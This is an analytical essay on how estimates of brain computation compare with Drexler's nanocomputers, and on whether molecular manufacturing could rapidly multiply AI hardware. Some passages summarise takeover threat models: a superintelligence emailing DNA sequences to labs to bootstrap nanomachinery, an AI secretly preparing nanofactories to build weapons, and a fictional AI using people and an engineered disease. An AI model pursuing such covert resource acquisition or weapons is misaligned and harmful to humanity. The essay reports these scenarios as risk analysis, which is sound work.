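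Rod logic would need electrical links to reach that speed. A nerve signal at 100 metres per second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in about a millisecond, while a mechanical signal crosses a centimetre of diamond in about a microsecond. A single mind that had to send mechanical signals across a cubic centimetre would therefore run only about a thousand times faster than a person.

### Merkle's billion to a trillion people

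Comparing amounts of computation, not just speeds, requires knowing roughly how much computation the brain performs. Merkle (1989) estimated this in three ways in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*.

- The brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, each handling about 10 signals a second, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second.
- The retina does about 10^10 simple additions a second, and the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.
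- A signal in an insulated nerve fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation, about a millimetre apart. Each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joule, so a brain with 10 watts to spend on signals can make at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations by reasoning that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travels about 100 millimetres, so it crosses roughly one synapse per jump.

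He settled on 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second for the human brain. He then imagined a desktop computer performing 10^25 gate operations per second and equated it with "a billion to a trillion human beings". Those numbers are 10^25 divided by 10^16 and by 10^13, so he counted one gate operation as equal to a synapse operation or an addition. If a simple arithmetic operation takes about 2,000 gate operations, the range falls to between half a million and half a billion people.

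Merkle gave no power figure for the desktop. In the same year, he estimated a loss of 1 zJ per interlock. At that rate, the desktop would give off at least 10 kilowatts of heat, about as much as several electric heaters.

He attached one important condition, that somebody must write software to take advantage of the hardware. Thomas Donaldson had raised a related point on a mailing list in June 1989. According to the quotation in Merkle's reply, Donaldson thought he might find reasons to doubt the brain estimate by up to a factor of ten, but considered that trivial compared with the question of what the estimate meant.

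### Forecasts from Moore's law

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the hardware argument before Drexler published anything on nanotechnology. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things it is specially wired to do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he extrapolated past trends and predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations per second, based on the retina. In 2022 NVIDIA sold a graphics card for about $1,600 that could perform about 8 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second, so his hardware forecast was good.

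Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. He summarised its reasoning in a message that November. He estimated that the brain needs 10^17 operations per second, that computers had reached 10^12, and that their power doubles every eighteen months. Closing the gap of 10^5 would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain in 2021.

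After that, he supposed, computers would do the research themselves, so each doubling would take 18 months of their own, faster time. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, adding up to three years, after which computing power "goes to infinity". He gave the date as about 2025.

This calculation does not use Drexler's figures. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence rather than speed. In a 1997 message he called mechanical nanotechnology an enormous waste of computing power, saying it takes thousands or millions of atoms to compute the position of one.

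Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) likewise based its dates on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. His upper estimate for the brain multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17 "ops", counting each bit as one operation. For his lower estimate he used Moravec's 10^14 ops.

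Starting from a supercomputer of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, he expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The later dates match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. Both forecasts held up, with IBM's Blue Gene/L passing 10^14 by 2005 and IBM's Summit passing 10^17 in 2018.

Bostrom's original article mentions molecular nanotechnology only in a note, as something to consider in the longer term. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, after which a forecaster has to look at what is physically feasible. He did not use molecular nanotechnology to predict dates because, he wrote, feasibility studies can at best show what will happen if people want it to happen, and cannot show when.

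Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), extended the trend much further. He predicted that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that a year's new hardware would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. At 10^16 calculations per second for each of 10^10 people, the new hardware would perform 10^35 calculations per second. If a calculation is one instruction, hardware as efficient as Drexler's processor would need 6 × 10^18 watts to run at that speed, about 35 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The forecast therefore requires hardware far more efficient than Drexler's reference design, such as reversible computers that almost never erase a bit.

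### Planet-sized computers

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Anders Sandberg (1999) asked what physics would allow a very advanced civilisation to build, but made no forecast. He took several figures from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. For rod logic he gave switching times on the order of nanoseconds, which is about the length of Drexler's clock cycle and ten times longer than a rod takes to move. For storage he used Drexler's estimate of about ten atoms per bit.

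Sandberg calculated that erasing each of 10^12 bits in a cubic centimetre 10^15 times a second would release 2.8 megawatts of heat and vaporise the material. His largest solid computer, Zeus, is a diamondoid sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius. Instead of rods, it uses reversible quantum-dot circuits that switch in about a picosecond. It runs at 4 kelvin and can radiate only 10^10 watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second.

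Sandberg's total for Zeus, up to 10^49 operations per second, contains an error. Most of the sphere holds communication links, and the processing nodes, each 0.3 millimetre wide, form a layer 1,350 metres thick. That layer has room for 5 × 10^28 nodes. Sandberg gave 5 × 10^37, which would fill the whole sphere more than 400,000 times. With one processor per node, the correct total is 5 × 10^40 operations per second.

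Sandberg added that each node would more likely be a cluster of up to 10^12 processors, which would more than make up the difference. The heat limit is harder to get around. Even at 5 × 10^40, Zeus could erase only one bit per 200 million operations. Sandberg set aside software limits, though he thought they might be more fundamental than physical ones.

### The sugar cube

The best-known quotation of Drexler's density figure is in Bostrom's (2003) philosophy paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they become technologically mature, almost no mature civilisations run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument depends on mature civilisations having enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people.

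Bostrom cited Drexler's outline of a system the size of a sugar cube, "excluding cooling and power supply", that performs 10^21 instructions per second. He made modest use of the estimate, describing it as a lower bound on what advanced civilisations could do because it uses only mechanisms that people already understand. He quoted the number and unit correctly, and he was right to exclude cooling and power supply, since 10^21 is the output of a cubic centimetre of cooled computer, not counting the pumps and generators.

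He also quoted another author's rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and said the estimate assumed only known nanotechnological designs. The missing power supply matters here because, at the efficiency of Drexler's processor, 10^42 instructions per second would take 6 × 10^25 watts, about a seventh of the Sun's output. A planet the size of Jupiter giving off that much heat would have a surface temperature of around 11,000 kelvin, nearly twice that of the Sun. A machine this fast would have to be spread out around its star or erase far fewer bits.

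Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human mental history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which also looks slightly low. If 100 billion people live 50 years each, they live for 1.5 × 10^20 seconds in total, and at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second this comes to 10^34 to 10^37 operations. Neither problem weakens his argument much, because a planetary computer a billion times slower than he assumed could still run the simulation in under three hours, even at the highest estimate.

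The printed version cites a book by Kurzweil, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and Bostrom's own 1998 article for the claim that the necessary hardware might be only decades away. Bostrom based the dates in that article on Moore's law, so Drexler's figures were not the evidence for the timing.

### Lost conditions and changed units

Later writers were less careful with the estimates. In a 2009 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, George Dvorsky retold the simulation argument. He repeated the figure of 10^21 instructions per second for a computer the size of a sugar cube but left out the condition about cooling and power. He also introduced the figure as an attempt to find an upper bound on computing power, whereas Bostrom had used it as a lower bound.

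A survey of nanotechnology for aerospace from around 2000 makes a more serious error. It credits Drexler with the possibility of computers running at 10^18 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^24 instructions per second. Drexler's 100-watt desktop machine would execute about 10^18 instructions per second, a million times fewer. The survey probably attaches the wrong unit to a figure in instructions per second. A rod-logic computer running at 10^24 instructions per second would need 60 megawatts, and with Drexler's cooling it would be a cube about 30 centimetres wide.

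Other authors converted the units correctly. Freitas gave Drexler's efficiency as 10^10 MIPS per watt, which is 10^16 instructions per joule. He listed a density of 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre together with the heat it produces, 10^12 watts per cubic metre. Quoting both numbers makes clear that the density depends on removing that heat.

### The argument in four premises

Few of these authors set out the hardware argument in full, but most versions rely on some or all of the same premises:

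1. A computer of this kind is physically possible.
2. Its operations can be compared with the brain's.
3. People or machines can build it.
4. Enough hardware leads to superintelligence.

The table divides the sugar cube's 10^21 instructions per second by several estimates of the brain's processing speed to get an equivalent number of brains, then divides the cube's 60 kilowatts of heat by that number. The estimate in the last row comes from a 2005 postscript to Bostrom's 1998 article. He reached it by scaling up from Blue Brain, a project that was simulating 10,000 neurons in great detail.

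| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Basis | Brains per sugar cube | Power per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Retina | 10 million | 6 milliwatts |
| 10^16 | Synapses, lower figure | 100,000 | 0.6 watt |
| 10^17 | Synapses, upper figure | 10,000 | 6 watts |
| 2 × 10^19 | Detailed simulation of neurons | 50 | 1.2 kilowatts |

The number of brains a sugar cube of nanocomputers could run falls from 10 million to 50, though the nanocomputer is unchanged. At 50 brains per cube, it would be about 50 times less efficient than a real brain, whose power use Merkle put at 25 watts. The figure of 2 × 10^19 may be low, because scaling 10,000 neurons up to the 10^11 in Bostrom's own estimate gives 2 × 10^20, or only five brains per cube.

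### Whether a machine's operations can be compared with a brain's

The range of estimates for the brain has not narrowed much. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and compared four methods, including modelling the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from a part that machines can already imitate. He concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. If the brain did require 10^21 FLOPS, the sugar-cube-sized computer would match one brain.

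One of his methods uses the Landauer limit. A brain running on 25 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 8 × 10^21 bits per second, so if each of its operations erases at least one bit, it can perform at most that many operations per second.

The estimates also count different kinds of operations. Each of Drexler's instructions does more computation than most of the operations in these estimates, since it uses enough interlocks for about 250 operations on 4-bit numbers. Comparing his instructions directly with synapse operations therefore probably understates the sugar cube's computing power, while Merkle's comparison with gate operations overstated that of his desktop. Sandberg later revisited Merkle's calculation in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warned of "apples-to-oranges" comparisons, and noted that one processor operation may not correspond to one floating-point operation.

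Memory is another constraint. Bostrom assumed in 1998 that a computer has about one byte of memory for each operation per second, which would make speed the bottleneck. The cooled sugar cube has room for about 10^18 bytes, or a thousandth of a byte for each instruction per second. At Bostrom's one byte per synapse, a brain with 5 × 10^14 synapses needs 5 × 10^14 bytes, so the cube could hold about 2,000 distinct minds, even if it were fast enough to run more. It could hold more if the minds shared data or if much of the memory were Drexler's denser but slower tape.

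### Whether the machine is possible and can be built

The engineering estimates support the premise of physical possibility best, and the argument holds even if they contain large errors. If friction and vibration waste a thousand times more energy than Drexler calculated, the sugar cube still executes 7 × 10^19 instructions per second, which would equal 700 brains at 10^17 operations per second each. The criticism that Drexler was too optimistic about friction therefore does not refute the premise, unless the parts cannot work at all.

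In 2021 Yudkowsky put forward a more general version of the premise, without rod logic, when he claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannel objected that synapses do analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that most of the energy goes into moving signals. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to Cannel. Rod logic adds to the thermodynamic argument a specific mechanism for using less energy.

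The premise that somebody can build the machine has much weaker support, since laboratories have so far placed only small groups of atoms. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* put the ability to make such products "a few decades away", and noted that engineers understood the principles of relays and stored programs long before anyone built a relay computer. A similarly long delay would be consistent with a sound design.

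In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), a company founded by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the speaker argued that whether advanced nanotechnology or AI came first, the other would probably follow within a few years. Nanotechnology would provide enough computing power to model the human brain directly, and AI would solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology. The case where nanotechnology comes first requires nanocomputers and the factories to make them, including machines that can copy themselves. If AI comes first, it has to run on other hardware, and Drexler's numbers describe what might happen afterwards.

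### Whether enough hardware is enough

Events since 1998 have partly tested the claim that enough hardware leads to superintelligence. Bostrom argued that year that earlier AI research had failed because its computers were only about as powerful as an insect's brain, and that faster machines would remove this obstacle. He expected neuroscientists to understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them by about 2012, though he called this a wild guess. He thought AI systems would then help design better ones, and superintelligence would soon follow.

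Supercomputers had passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, and he wrote in a postscript that year that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Hardware at that level was therefore not sufficient by itself, but it may still have been necessary, since the AI systems of the 2020s came from training neural networks on far more powerful computers. Those systems did not come from copying the brain's circuits, the route Bostrom had described.

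Matching the brain in operations per second is also weak evidence about learning. Drexler later compared neural networks with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and estimated that a machine running at 10^15 FLOPS would have about a thousand times the brain's capacity. This implies about 10^12 FLOPS for the brain, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate. But he seems to have compared only trained networks, and training a network takes far more computation than using it.

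### What the authors have said since

In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that his 1998 article had outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033 rather than predicted it, and that all things considered he thought the probability was below 50 per cent. In a 2009 piece for Edge, an online magazine, he listed advanced molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. In that scenario, building the first superintelligence would not require a nanocomputer.

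Yudkowsky's recent work follows the same order. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's companion website, refers to the book's argument that superintelligent machines could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people on existing computer hardware. It then uses the molecular machinery of living things as a guide to what such machines might go on to build. The claimed speedup is a hundredth of the one in *Engines of Creation* and does not depend on a new kind of computer.

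Drexler himself turned to the risks of AI. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* says his more recent research focuses on his approach, Comprehensive AI Services. In this approach, many AI systems that each perform particular tasks take the place of a single superintelligent agent.

All the advances in AI up to 2026 were made with silicon chips. At its peak rate, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site would perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second at 4-bit precision, slightly more than the number of instructions per second that Bostrom's sugar cube would perform. Each of the site's operations is much smaller than one of the cube's instructions, and the site uses about 1,700 times as much power. Still, dividing the site's rate by estimates of the brain's, much as Merkle and Bostrom did, already makes such a site equal to between 14,000 and 14 million brains.

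## Molecular manufacturing as a way to multiply computing hardware fast

A handful of nanocomputers would do little to speed up AI. Some accounts of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, require a lot of new hardware quickly. Molecular manufacturing seems able to provide it because a machine that can build almost anything to atomic specification could also build a copy of itself. Those copies would make more copies, and once there were enough of them, they could switch to making computers.

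### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* describes a hypothetical replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Its assembler arms would read their instructions from a bumpy polymer tape. An arm would need about a million atoms, and a simple computer to control the system would need about 100 million. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin.

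He also assumed that the replicator could add a million atoms a second. Fast enzymes handle nearly a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing about fifty million times as fast. At that speed, a replicator of a billion atoms copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy starts work at once, the number of replicators after t seconds is

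N = 2^(t/1000)

At 1,000 seconds per doubling, ten hours (36,000 seconds) allows 36 doublings, which turns one replicator into 2^36 ≈ 6.9 × 10^10. If only the original replicator made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

A replicator made of a billion atoms as heavy as carbon weighs 2 × 10^-17 kilogram, so 69 billion of them would weigh about 1.4 milligrams and the bottle would not look very different. Reaching a tonne takes 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's statement that they would weigh a ton in less than a day. In a later version of the idea, also described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the replicators multiply in a chemical bath until the chemicals run out or a signal reprograms them to make products.

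The copying time is plausible, since bacteria can copy themselves about as quickly under good conditions. Their growth stops when they run out of food.

### A factory on a desk

Drexler's technical proposal of 1991 and 1992 replaced the swarm with a factory of specialised machines that together can make every part of the factory. Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes on a conversation with Drexler emphasise the difference between the manufacturing described in *Engines of Creation* and that in *Nanosystems*.

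The factory works by convergent assembly, in which small machines make small blocks and larger machines join them into bigger ones. Drexler's illustration was a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Ten such levels allow for 10^30 parts, more than the 5 × 10^28 atoms in a tonne of carbon, so ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car.

In the *Nanosystems* design, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises it, sorting devices pick molecules out of a solution and turn them the right way round. Fast, repetitive mills then build the molecules into blocks up to a micrometre wide, and robot arms assemble the blocks into the product. Each stage handles the same mass per hour as the one before but in much heavier pieces, so the larger machines can work far more slowly. A factory weighing about a kilogram would make a product of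 about the same weight, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. If the factory can make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about the same time.

Building the first desktop factory still requires small machines that copy themselves or build larger numbers of other machines. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single arm placing two million atoms a second would take 800 billion years to assemble a one-kilogram factory.

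### Nanotechnology in arguments about takeoff

Yudkowsky has described much the same route from AI to nanotechnology since 2008. It resembles Drexler's 1981 plan to start from proteins, with a superintelligence in place of the chemists:

1. It works out how proteins fold, so that it can design ones that do what it wants.
2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order.
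3. Somebody mixes the proteins that arrive, and they form a crude artificial ribosome controlled by sound.
4. That device builds better machines, which build better ones, until the AI has diamondoid machinery.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that this might take about a week. His essay *AGI Ruin*, quoted in titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), describes a later version ending with "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. He presented this plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so showing that it fails would not rule out others.

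More hardware results from this sequence rather than causing it. The AI is already superintelligent at step 1, on whatever computers it has. Nanocomputers would then let it run faster or in more copies.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations that spread through trade, and he thought futurists tend to overestimate how self-sufficient a small group can be. A factory that makes all its own parts is an extreme case of self-sufficiency. He did not dispute the engineering, and wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* "is likely to be very wrong".

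Hanson also expects growth to speed up. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he divides human history into eras in which the population or economy doubled every 250,000 years, then every 1,000 years, and now every 15 years. If the next transition shortens the doubling time by a similar factor, between 67 and 250, the world economy would double every three to twelve weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether that growth would happen everywhere or in one place.

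Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He retold the mail-order scenario and described an AI that secretly prepares nanofactories, then uses them to make weapons across the globe. To explain the takeoff itself, he relied more on better software and an AI's ability to obtain existing computers. In the main scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional AI works through people, ordinary computers and an engineered disease before it has molecular machines.

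Work on an "industrial explosion", published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also puts nanotechnology last. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots build more robots and factories without human help, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could reproduce itself without nanotechnology if labour were free. Forethought reports that he got roughly one doubling a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

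### Designing the machines without experiments

The one-week estimate assumes that a superintelligence can design working machines almost entirely by calculation. Step 1 now looks much easier than it did in 2008, because the AI system AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but designing tools that build diamond is a different problem.

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed the attempts. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures with it and run many tools in parallel by 2023, with commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of its output was theoretical.

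One of its papers tested a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and presses them onto a diamond surface. The carbon bonded readily, but pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and it took less energy to pull the carbon off with the tool than to leave it on the surface. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Later simulations by the same researchers found that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal thought unlikely. The calculations also showed that if two tools touched, they could fuse or one could pull hydrogen off the other, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

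Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images before switching to silicon. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, but with diamond they had to move the tip to a metal sample and back.

titotal judged in 2023 that the field was "fairly dead", although a new technique might revive it. The carbon experiments on silicon in 2026 have partly overtaken that judgement. They also support his wider point, because a designer who trusted the calculations for that reaction would have rejected a tool that works.

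Defenders of the fast scenario reply that AI would shorten the research. They argue that an AI could wait weeks for quantum simulations to finish and could put far more effort into theory than human researchers ever have. But faster thinking would not speed up experiments. Suppose a programme would take people 30 years, with 27 spent thinking and 3 spent waiting for experimental results that cannot be hurried. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish in just over 3 years. More laboratories would shorten this, but only for experiments that do not depend on one another's results.

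There is also a circularity. If an AI needs much more computing power to invent nanotechnology, nanocomputers cannot be where it gets that power.

Engineered bacteria, which other defenders say could replace diamondoid machines, may do so in a weapon but do not help with making computers, because bacteria do not make logic rods.

### The first replicator

Even with a perfect design, someone must build the first machine by slower means. Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take about 1,600 years to build at Oak Ridge's pace, with two atoms per move, or 16 years at the speed he projected for a first device.

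Drexler proposed letting molecules assemble themselves into the early machines. Replying to Hanson's critique, he wrote that since *Engines of Creation* the largest atomically precise three-dimensional structures had grown from hundreds of atoms to many millions, and that the remaining barriers were mostly conceptual and institutional. Many millions of atoms is the right size for an arm, but these structures come from the molecular sciences, where molecules largely assemble themselves. None of them places reactive molecules on command at anywhere near a million steps a second.

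### Feedstock, power and heat

The Nanofactory Collaboration says that a nanofactory needs electricity, cooling and simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene. A kilogram of carbon requires about 1.3 kilograms of natural gas, or roughly 2 cubic metres. If each step wastes one bond's energy, the factory uses about 4 kilowatts to make a kilogram an hour. Six litres of water a minute, about the flow of a kitchen tap, could remove that heat while warming by 10 degrees.

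One factory is therefore easy to run. The trouble comes with doubling, because demand doubles too.

| Hours after the first factory starts | Factories | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 18 | 260,000 | 1 gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces |
| 28 | 270 million | More natural gas than the world produces |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity output |

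Burning the hydrogen left over from the gas could supply much of the electricity, but the factories would still need a supply of gas. Exponential growth would last about a day at most. After that, the factories could multiply only as fast as they built wells, pipelines and power plants.

Machines that ran on sunlight and took carbon from the air would not need the pipelines, but they would have much less energy. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 9 kilowatt-hours, on top of the 4 for assembly. If the machines turned a fifth of average sunlight into useful work, each square metre of them could produce a kilogram every two weeks. Their number could double quickly while there were few of them, but growth would slow once they shaded one another.

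Heat is a bigger problem for free-floating replicators because they do more work per kilogram. With the same energy loss per step, a kilogram of Drexler's 1986 replicators gives off about 14 kilowatts, enough to boil a litre of water in under half a minute. A bottle that loses 100 watts to the room could hold only about 7 grams of them, a limit they would reach after about 13 hours.

### Copying errors

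Suppose that any misplaced atom ruins a copy. If the chance of an error per atom is e, and a copy has n atoms, the chance that the copy works is about exp(−en). Each generation then multiplies the population by 1 plus that chance, instead of by 2. For a replicator of a billion atoms that takes 1,000 seconds per copy:

| Errors per atom placed | Copies that work | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | 99.9% | 17 minutes |
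| 1 in 10^10 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 10^9 | 37% | 37 minutes |
| 1 in 10^8 | 0.005% | 6 months |

Between the last two rows, a tenfold rise in the error rate makes growth about 7,000 times slower. Drexler projected one error in 100,000 steps for a first device. At that rate, each copy would contain 10,000 errors and almost no copies would work.

The assumption is harsh, because many misplaced atoms would do no damage, and a factory can test its parts and discard bad ones before assembly, wasting only the material. This is a good reason to prefer the factory to the replicator. A block a micrometre wide has around 10^11 atoms, so at one error in 10^12 about a tenth of the blocks would contain a mistake, and blocks would have to tolerate some mistakes. Laboratories have reached about one failure in 15 attempts, and at that rate a machine would have to find and repair nearly every mistake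 as it worked.

### From a kilogram of product to a working computer

A factory that made rod-logic processors would hardly need to copy itself. A 100-megawatt data centre could power 7 × 10^14 of Drexler's processors at the recalculated 145 nanowatts each, and they would weigh about 90 grams in total. Adding a megabyte of memory for each would bring the weight to about 1.2 kilograms, which one desktop factory could make in a little over an hour.

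Based on the energy figures above, this machine would perform about 10^5 times as many 4-bit operations as a site using the same power to run NVIDIA's Rubin chips. The gain comes from the processors' efficiency. The number of factories hardly matters, because more processors would be useless without more electricity.

To work as a computer, the kilogram also needs cooling, links between processors, and software that runs across several hundred trillion of them. An AI might do the design work quickly, but somebody would still have to test the system, which could take longer than the hour a factory needs to make the parts.

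### How fast silicon has multiplied

AI companies have been adding computing capacity quickly without self-copying machines. The research group Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of NVIDIA's H100. In Epoch AI's table, chips sold by NVIDIA and Google came to about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later, nearly a sixfold increase.

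Growth has since slowed. An estimate covering the years from 2022 was 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, from October 2026, gives a newer figure of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown but could not rule out chance or a lull between generations of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google chips worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than the combined sales of all the makers in the 2024 data in the third quarter of that year.

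These figures count chips delivered, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page explains that installing them may take more time. Individual sites have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Peak operations also understate the improvement. In the year to late 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6 times, but the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times.

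| What doubles | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Calculation |
| Drexler's nanofactory | 1 hour | 10 hours | Calculation |
| Economy in a late industrial explosion | 1 week | 10 weeks | Forethought's argument |
| Largest AI data centre | 7 months | 6 years | Measured since 2024 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 7.5 years | Measured since 2024 |
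| Self-reproducing economy with free labour | 1 year | 10 years | Binder's estimate |
| World economy today | 15 years | 150 years | Historical record |

Measured growth in chips is faster than growth in Binder's economy because AI is taking a growing share of an economy that is itself growing slowly. AI's share cannot keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and thought that building computing capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes. A self-copying industry would not need to take its growth from other industries.

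In theory, a nanofactory that copies itself in an hour doubles about 6,600 times faster than chip sales, which double every nine months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the nine months reflects the growth of a whole industry, including mines, chip factories, power supplies and customers, while the hour covers only one machine copying itself with all its inputs at hand. Supporters would have to show that one machine can make all its own parts from simple chemicals, that few enough of its copies fail, and that the energy supply can keep up.

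The efficiency advantage is easier to defend than the speed advantage, and it would remain large even after a long delay. A 10^5-fold gain at fixed power equals about 17 doublings, which would take more than 12 years at the current growth rate of chip sales. If chips keep doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, they will be 13 times as efficient after a decade of research on nanofactories, but rod logic that performed as Drexler calculated would still do nearly 8,000 times as much computation per joule as those chips.
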